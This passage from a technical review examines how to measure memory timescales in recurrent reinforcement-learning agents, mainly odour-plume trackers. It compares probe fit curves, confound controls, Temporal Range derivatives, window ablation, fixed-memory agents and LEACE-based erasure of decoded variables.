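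Elapsed time mainly affects long windows, because a long average that starts from zero takes longer to reach its typical level. If episodes last 100 steps and a whiff begins at each step with probability 0.1, the step number alone would explain about 1% of the variance of the encounter average at a span of 8 and 26% at a span of 47.

The regression should include a separate constant for each time step or short block of steps, since the average does not rise in a straight line. It should account for position in a similar way, because concentration falls steeply with distance from the source.

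Several recent studies have tested whether timing could explain a probe's results. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) examines whether a video model's internal states show when it has processed enough video to answer a question. It requires the probe to do better than a "stopwatch" that uses only the elapsed time. Another baseline, which used only brightness, contrast and motion, scored between 0.58 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance, so simple properties of the input carried some of the signal.

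*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) probes robot-control models for the fraction of a task that remains and compares the results with shuffled labels. Shuffled labels are a weaker control, because anything that changes steadily during the task, such as the position of the robot's arm, could predict progress.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer when inserted elsewhere. States from early positions do so more often, so a probe could score above chance by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among states from the same position in a sequence. All 50 probes still scored higher than the shuffled controls, so they detected more than position. An experimenter can apply the same control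 to odour agents by lining up mismatched episodes at their first step, so that the mismatched fit includes whatever elapsed time can predict.

Adding a confound to a regression removes its influence only if the confound is measured well. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons that represented the probability of choosing an action and found that 38% of them were misclassified as action-value neurons. When they added the animal's actual choice to the regression, 36% were still misclassified, because a single choice is a very noisy measure of the probability behind it.

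When signals are slow, adding the confounds does not make the standard significance test more reliable. Harris describes an approximate test that compares pairs of sessions. It takes one session's neural activity and removes everything that a linear fit can predict from either session's confounds. It then checks whether the remaining activity matches that session's history variable better than the other session's.

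Controlling for confounds can also hide real memory. If an agent turns because of the odour average in its hidden state, its heading and later position will partly reflect that average, and including them will reduce the hidden state's apparent contribution. It is best to report the fit both with and without the movement variables.

### A protocol for the fit curve

These controls require only small changes to the basic procedure:

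1. Divide whole episodes at random into three sets, one for fitting, one for choosing the window and one for the final score. Keep the mix of wind conditions and successful episodes similar across the sets.
2. At each window length, fit one regression with the confounds alone and another that adds the hidden state. Plot both curves.
3. Repeat the fits with each episode's hidden states paired with the history variable and confounds from another episode in the same wind condition. Line up the two episodes at their first step and cut them to the same length. Use at least 20 random pairings and plot their spread.
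4. Repeat the fits on at least 20 untrained networks of the same size, with different random weights.
5. Choose the window on the second set of episodes and report its R² on the third.
6. Report an interval for the position of the peak as well as for its height.

The untrained networks should receive the inputs recorded from the trained agent. If they controlled the agent's movement, they would probably lose the plume quickly and receive quite different odor inputs. Their decoding scores may be high because even random recurrent networks retain many recent inputs.

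The third set of episodes is necessary because the best of many scores is partly due to luck. Neighbouring windows give such similar fits that choosing among them adds only a small bias. The bias is larger if the experimenter also chooses the best unit, the ridge penalty or the type of average, so the experimenter should use the second set for those choices too.

To estimate the interval, the experimenter can draw episodes at random with replacement until each set has its original size, then recompute the curve and record its peak. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the peaks form an approximate interval. The experimenter has to divide the episodes into fitting and scoring sets before resampling, or copies of the same episode could end up in both. The Transmitter warns that this method, the bootstrap, can fail in some circumstances. One is a peak at the edge of the range of windows,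 where the interval cannot extend any further. It therefore helps to list all the windows that score almost as well as the best.

Estimating how much the result would vary if training were repeated requires counting each trained agent as one observation, because an interval from one agent's episodes does not include that variation. Based on the published windows of the five odour agents, the 95% interval for the mean window is about 6 to 12 steps for concentration and 37 to 58 steps for encounters. The difference between the two peaks is much larger than the variation between agents. But these intervals do not cover errors common to all five agents, and both elapsed time and the definition of an encounter could lengthen the encounter window in every agent.

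## Does the agent use what the probe finds?

Even when tests rule out chance as the explanation for a fit curve, the curve can describe information that has no effect on the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent has two hidden units. Unit B stores the average odour but does not feed into unit A, and the layer that computes the action uses only unit A. A probe would recover the average with an R² of 1, but changing unit B would not change the agent's actions.

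The hidden state probably holds some information that the agent does not use. Even a random network retains recent inputs, and training may not remove them as long as they do not lower the reward.

### Stored but unused

Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, trained small recurrent networks with a matrix memory to read key-value pairs scattered among noise and then return the value for a given key. Thirteen networks failed to learn this, with accuracies of about 3% to 14%. But a ridge probe recovered 52% of the values from their memory, compared with 5% when it used the key of a different pair. These networks had stored about half of the pairs but had not learned to look them up.

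A network can also stop using information that is still decodable. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) examines a gated recurrent network that tracks a belief about a hidden process. Part of that belief affects only the predictions of later symbols, not the next one. To measure how much the network used this part, the experimenters swapped it between the hidden states of paired sequences and recorded how the later predictions changed. After fine-tuning, the network's use of this part fell to 1% of the original level, although about half of the part was still decodable.

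An agent can also use a memory that a linear probe fits poorly, so a poor fit does not prove that the agent works without memory. In *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026), setting one memory block to zero cut recall accuracy to between 0.02% and 3.4% in three networks, while zeroing a second block left accuracy above 99%. The first block was essential, but ridge probes could not recover the stored values closely from the memory.

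### Derivatives: Temporal Range

One way to test use is to measure how much each past observation affects the agent's outputs. Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, reduce these effects to a single number of steps:

1. Run the trained agent and take a window of T observations (32 in their experiments).
2. For every observation x_t and every later output y_s, calculate the matrix of derivatives J_{s,t} = ∂y_s/∂x_t. It describes how a tiny change in the observation would change the agent's scores for its possible actions.
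3. Reduce each matrix to its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
4. Average the norms over all later outputs to get a weight w_t for each observation.
5. Calculate the weighted average of the observations' lags.

In symbols,

w_t = (1/(T − t)) · Σ_{s=t+1}^{T} ‖J_{s,t}‖

Temporal Range = Σ_t w_t (T − t) / Σ_t w_t

The derivatives measure how an observation affects the action through the hidden state, whereas the odour agents' Jacobian timescales describe only the hidden state. Computing the derivatives requires access to the network but not to the environment's equations.

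Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues prove that the Temporal Range is exactly k if the agent's only output comes at the end of the window and copies the observation from k steps earlier. For linear agents with one final output, they also derive the weighted average lag from a few basic requirements. But real agents act at every step, and the formula measures all lags from the end of the window, even for an observation that affected a much earlier action.

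Take an agent that copies the previous observation perfectly at every step. Its true lag is always 1. An observation 20 steps before the end of the window nevertheless enters the formula with a lag of 20 and a weight of 1/20. With T = 32, the result is 31/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/31), or 7.7. For a delay of k, a perfect copier's range is

(T − k) / (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/(T − 1))

This table compares these values with the ranges measured on copying tasks. LEM (Long Expressive Memory) is a recurrent network designed for long memories, and LinOSS is a linear model whose units oscillate.

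| Delay k | Perfect copier, by the formula | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 7.9 | 17.3 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 10.5 | 17.3 | 14.7 |
| 10 | 18.4 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 16.7 |

For short delays, the measured ranges are much closer to the formula's values than to k. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the high values in LEM and LinOSS to slow patterns in those networks, but at k = 1 the formula alone accounts for most of the excess. Their appendix supports the formula as the explanation. When they used the largest norm in step 4 instead of the average, the four architectures scored between 15.5 and 16.0 at k = 1, close to the 16 that the formula gives for a perfect copier with that change.

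The range rises with k in LEM and LinOSS, and less regularly in the other two. However, the agents had not fully learned the longer delays. At k = 10 they scored between 0.41 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the ranges there partly reflect agents that were looking in the wrong place.

The formula also compresses differences between exponential memories. With T = 32, spans of 8 and 46 give ranges of 10.9 and 14.5, and no exponential memory can score above 16. Measuring each lag from the output it affects, as s − t, would remove the distortion, and a perfect copier would then score k.

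### Temporal Range on CartPole

In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The current observation normally contains almost everything it needs, but another version hides the positions, and a third adds noise as well. The measured ranges were:

| Version | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full observation | 9.9 | 1.9 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Hidden positions | 12.5 | 4.4 | 13.7 | 12.5 |
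| Hidden positions and noise | 12.3 | 9.8 | 15.3 | 14.2 |

One passage of the paper gives about 1 for the GRU and about 3 for LEM with full observation. A later passage gives about 2 and about 10, which matches the table, so the table is the safer source.

Hiding the positions raised the range by 2.5 to 4.1 steps in three architectures but hardly changed it in LinOSS. This is fair evidence that most of the agents relied on older observations when the current one was incomplete.

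The absolute values are harder to interpret. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues conclude that LEM and LSTM agents rely on a long history even when the task does not require it. But the formula also gives 9.9 for an exponential memory with a span of only 5, in which the past observations that matter are on average 3 steps old. The GRU's value of 1.9 is unexpectedly low, since an agent that is equally sensitive to its past throughout the window cannot score below 7.7. Either the GRU's sensitivity varied greatly within the window, or the calculation differed from the published formula.

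### What derivatives miss

A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, so it can miss a memory that stores one of two values. Suppose a tanh unit stores a T-maze cue by saturating near +1 or −1. A slight change in the cue would hardly move the unit, so the derivative would be close to zero, even though reversing the cue would reverse the agent's turn.

Temporal Range also leaves out the effect of the current observation, so it measures how old the relevant past observations are but not how much they matter compared with the current one. An agent that relies almost entirely on its current input can have the same range as one that relies entirely on memory.

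For the odour agents, the units of measurement would also matter. Multiplying all inputs by the same factor does not affect the range, but rescaling only odour does. It would be better to calculate separate ranges for odour and wind. Neither would include how a whiff affects later observations by changing the agent's movement, because the derivatives treat the observations as fixed.

### Window ablation

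Window ablation, which Wijmans and colleagues used on their blind navigators, tests larger changes by rebuilding the hidden state at every step from only the last m observations. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tried windows of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 observations. The last four columns show the window at which each architecture scored highest:

| Task | Shortest tested window that should suffice | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
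|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, k = 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Copy, k = 3 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Copy, k = 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Copy, k = 10 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| CartPole, full observation | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| CartPole, hidden positions | More than 1 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |

In 12 of the 16 copying results, the best window was the shortest one that included the observation to be copied. In the other four, it was longer. The best window tracks the true delay much better than Temporal Range does. At k = 1, the best windows were 2 to 4 steps, while the Temporal Ranges were 8 to 12.

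The paper says performance recovers once the window exceeds the range. This is roughly true for k = 10, where the ranges were 12 to 17 and the best window was 16. But no window between 8 and 16 was tried, and any window of 11 or more contains the observation the agent needs.

In a second test, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured the range in small LEM agents and used it to choose windows for larger ones. At k = 10, a window of 18 steps scored 0.98 and one of 9 steps scored 0.05, as expected, because the shorter window cannot contain the observation from ten steps ago. At k = 3, the full window of 14 steps scored 0.97 and the halved window of 7 steps scored 0.84, and both were long enough to contain the needed observation. In these tests, the range therefore gave a window that was long enough, but not the shortest one that would work.

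### The effect of an unfamiliar hidden state

Cutting off history removes information and also puts the network in an unfamiliar situation. During training with uninterrupted memory, the network acts from a freshly started hidden state only at the beginning of an episode, but with m = 1 it has to do so at every step. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest this is the likely reason a single observation was sometimes not enough even in the full version of CartPole.

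Other results also suggest that a rebuilt state is not simply a normal state with less information. At k = 10, the LSTM scored 0.90 with 16 observations but averaged only 0.23 over all seven windows. If its score had stayed at 0.90 with 32 and 64 observations, the average would have been at least 0.39, so a longer history must have lowered the score.

The larger LEM agents also scored higher with rebuilt memories than with continuous ones (0.98 against 0.56 for k = 10). Old content may have interfered with the continuous memory. But the continuous scores come from the end of training, so a difference between training and test conditions may explain part of the gap.

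Training new agents under the same limit avoids the problem of unfamiliar states, but it no longer tests the original agent. The experimenter could also start each rebuild from a hidden state from another episode instead of from zeros. If the results depend strongly on the starting state, the experimenter should not read the recovery point as a memory length.

For the odour agents, an ordinary window ablation would remove old wind readings along with old odour readings. An experimenter could instead feed the network its full wind history and replace only the odour readings older than m steps with readings from another episode. An exponential average with a span of 8 puts 95% of its weight on the last 12 steps, while one with a span of 46 spreads that weight over the last 69. If a 46-step encounter memory helps the agent, performance should therefore keep improving as m increases well past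 12, the number of steps of history that the feedforward agents had.

### Agents built with a set memory

An experimenter can also fix the memory length in advance, train a separate agent for each length and compare their performance. The Q-learning odour agents mentioned earlier are an example. They respond to the strength of recent odour and to the share of the last T steps in which odour was present. If odour was absent throughout those T steps, they retrace their path.

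The agents' average performance peaked at a window length of T = 20. With a much shorter window, they started to search during brief gaps inside the plume. With a longer one, they noticed too late that they had left it. At T = 1, 79% of them reached the source, compared with 95% at T = 20 and 94% at T = 50. A long memory barely lowered the success rate, but it made the agents slower to reach the source.

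The match that Zhao and colleagues cite between the best memory and the typical gap comes from this result, but it is loose. Gaps in the plume lasted about 10 steps on average and varied enormously. The best window also depended on what the agents did after losing the odour. It fell from 20 steps to 3 in the same plume when they moved at random instead of retracing their path.

Zhao and colleagues trained their own agents to search for odour in the wake of a cylinder. The agents had an LSTM, and their "memory length" is the length of the segments used to train it. In one fast, irregular flow, agents trained on segments of 5 readings succeeded 0.2% of the time, while those trained on segments of 10 readings succeeded 84.7% of the time.

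The segment length limits how far back training can connect an action with an earlier observation. It does not limit what the LSTM carries while it searches, because its hidden state continues from the start of the search. Training also ran the network for 10 steps before each segment, so even a short segment started with a realistic hidden state.

Zhao and colleagues explain the optimum near 10 readings with a model of an agent that sweeps from side to side after losing the odour. The agent's average speed towards the source is zero until its memory covers N readings, and highest at N·e^{1/γ} readings, where γ describes how quickly uncertainty about direction grows with distance. With N = 6 and γ = 2, the best memory is 9.9 readings. However, they estimated N from the same simulations, so the model does not independently predict the threshold near 6 readings. For easier searches, they found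 that γ = 1 fits better, which would put the best memory at about 16 readings.

### A timer and a filtered wind estimate

Piro, Carbone and colleagues (2026), in *Smart strategies to navigate turbulent odor plumes reorienting to local wind*, gave their agent even less memory of odour. It stores only the time since its last detection. It also keeps an exponential average of the local wind and moves relative to that estimate. They varied the time constant of the average from 1 to 100 steps.

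In a mild wind, about 90% of searches succeeded regardless of the wind memory, compared with 50% to 70% for a standard strategy of surging upwind and sweeping crosswind. So an agent can track at least this plume well without averaging past odour.

Without a prevailing wind, the agents' performance depended heavily on the length of their wind memory. The best time constants were about 3 to 7 steps, close to the 7 steps over which odour detections stayed correlated. Shorter memories followed every fluctuation, and much longer ones averaged unrelated gusts into a meaningless direction. With the longest memories, the agents did worse than a simple spiral search.

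Piro and colleagues also trained agents with one length of wind memory and tested them with another. In the mild wind, agents trained and tested with a 1-step memory did as well as those trained and tested with a 100-step memory, but performance fell most when the researchers swapped these two extremes. The agents had adapted their strategies to their memory. Those with a long memory made broad sweeps, and those with a short one wandered irregularly.

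An agent can therefore depend on a memory length that the task does not require. Experiments that fix the memory length measure which lengths work for a task, and a network that learns its own memory length may end up with any of them. A best length of 20 steps in one plume neither confirms nor contradicts a fit-curve peak at 47 steps in a network trained on a different plume.

### Removing a decoded direction

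To test whether an agent uses one particular memory, an experimenter can remove it from the hidden state and see what changes. Elazar and colleagues developed this method, amnesic probing, in 2021 for the language model BERT. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, set out the steps:

1. Fit a probe to check that the information is present.
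2. Remove it from the model's internal state and confirm that a new probe can no longer find it.
3. Measure how much worse the model does its task.
4. Remove the same number of random directions and compare the damage.
5. Add the correct information back and check that performance recovers.

The removal in step 2 is difficult because the simplest method, deleting the direction given by the probe's weights, can leave some of v behind and damage other information. In the earlier example, unit A carries v + z and unit B carries z, so the probe computes v as A − B. Deleting that direction leaves only the sum A + B, which is v + 2z. A new probe can still recover v from this sum with an R² of 0.2, and z can no longer be recovered exactly.

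*Refit the Probe* found that this failure is usual. When one direction was deleted from networks trained to track a running count or state, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. The variable is still there, so we can't tell whether the network needs it by checking for a large drop in performance.

Elazar and colleagues repeated the deletion, fitting a new probe each time, until probes did little better than chance. This can also remove much other information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues needed 779 deletions to remove grammatical roles from BERT this way, and its accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 9%. But 779 random deletions reduced accuracy to 5%, so the drop is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles.

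LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) worked better. It removed 41 directions, and accuracy fell to 87%, compared with 94% after 41 random deletions. Adding the correct labels back raised accuracy to 97%, whereas after the repeated deletions it raised accuracy only to 87%.

### How LEACE removes an average

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives the LEACE formula for a single number, such as an odour average. For a hidden state h with mean μ, it is

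r(h) = h − σ · (σᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ)

Here σ lists each unit's covariance with the history variable, and Σ contains the covariances between units. The term σᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) is the linear probe's prediction minus its mean. The formula subtracts from each unit the part that varies with this prediction. Afterwards, no unit or weighted sum of units is correlated with the variable. Of all linear edits that remove these correlations, LEACE changes the hidden state least. In the two-unit example, both units end up carrying exactly z.

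The astronomy study used it to erase the apparent size of an object at one layer. A new probe's R² fell from 0.90 to about zero, but within one processing step the size was almost as readable as before. The model had evidently kept other information from which it could recompute the size. A recurrent network could similarly recompute erased information over time, from nonlinear traces of the past or from new observations.

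Checks have become stricter as a result. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) accepts an erasure only if a new probe's R² on unseen data is at most 0.02, and compares the damage from the erasure with the damage from 999 matched random ones. For an agent, the experimenter should repeat the R² check on the edited run, because its hidden states may differ from those used to fit the eraser.

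### Removal in recurrent networks and agents

*Refit the Probe* includes LSTM and GRU networks that track whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even. Deleting up to 100 of a layer's 128 directions removed 97% of the LSTM's accuracy above chance and 78% of the GRU's. Deleting the same number at random removed 0% and 2%. This is strong evidence that the networks need those directions, although the removal was incomplete. A new probe still scored 86% on the LSTM and 65% on the GRU, where chance is 50%.

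The comparison was weaker when the networks had to count open brackets. Deleting 100 of the probe's directions lowered the LSTM's performance by 86%, but deleting 100 random directions lowered it by 63%. With 32 directions, the drops were 57% and 28%.

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on recurrent agents in small mazes. The agents saw only the squares around them and kept their memory between attempts at the same maze. Li and colleagues used the directions of the hidden state that correlated best with the agent's route, rather than a probe for a history variable.

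Researchers gave an agent the hidden state of another agent that had already learned the maze, but randomised everything except the directions the probe found. The agent typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps, compared with 250 when it had to explore. Randomising only those directions removed the advantage. The agents therefore use the information in these directions, but the test does not show which past observations it came from or how old those observations were.

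A decoded direction can also have very little effect on what a model does. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) tests robot-control models in which a probe can read a rotation that the robot did not command. Changing only the decoded direction shifted the measure of the models' turning by at most 0.015. Changing the rest of the same internal state shifted it by as much as 0.71, so edits at that point could affect the turn.

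### Erasing one window from an odour agent

The same test would be straightforward for the odour agents, since an experimenter can edit all 64 units. Erasing the average for a single step and comparing the next action with the original one would measure how much that action depends on the average. Erasing it at every step would show whether the agent still reaches the source, but the edits would accumulate and move the hidden state further from those that occurred in training.

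The experimenter could repeat the erasure for every window length and plot the change in behaviour against window length. This curve would measure use but would be about as broad as the fit curve. With uncorrelated input, averages with spans of 8 and 16 share 89% of their variance. If the hidden state holds both perfectly, erasing the first reduces the R² for the second from 1 to 0.11. A change in behaviour would therefore show that the agent uses recent odour, but not whether it uses 8 steps or 16.

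Erasing the 8-step average would also remove 40% of the variance of the current odour reading, and more if odour changes slowly. To test memory alone, the experimenter should first subtract from the average whatever the current observation predicts, then erase only the remainder.

### Comparing the timescales

These methods can give different numbers for the same memory even when all of them work. Take a single unit with a span of 8 that directly sets the action, and uncorrelated input. The fit curve peaks at 8 steps, and the unit's time constant is 4.0 steps. The past observations that affect the action are on average 4.5 steps old, but the published Temporal Range formula gives 10.9 with a 32-step window. A window ablation needs 12 steps to keep 95% of the weight. Timescales should therefore agree with the peak only after conversion, and only under the conditions in this table:

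| Method | What it measures | When its timescale should match the peak | When it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence Jacobian | How quickly small disturbances fade in the hidden state | The network forgets at a single rate; the time constant is then about half the span | The network has several rates, or its slow patterns carry something other than odour |
| Temporal Range | The average age of the past observations that affect the actions | One exponential average drives the actions, and the experimenter corrects for the length of the window | The average is idle, other inputs matter more, or the memory is saturated |
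| Window ablation | How much recent history the agent needs to perform normally | The average is the only useful memory; recovery then comes at about 1.5 times the span | The agent also needs old wind readings, or the rebuilt states are unfamiliar |
| Agents with a set memory | Which memory lengths work best for the task | One length is clearly best, and training has led the network to it | Many lengths work equally well, or the two agents search differently after losing the odour |
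| Removing a decoded average | Whether the actions depend on linearly readable information about that average | The agent uses the best-fitting average; the effect is then largest near the peak | The average is idle, or the agent can rebuild it from other information |
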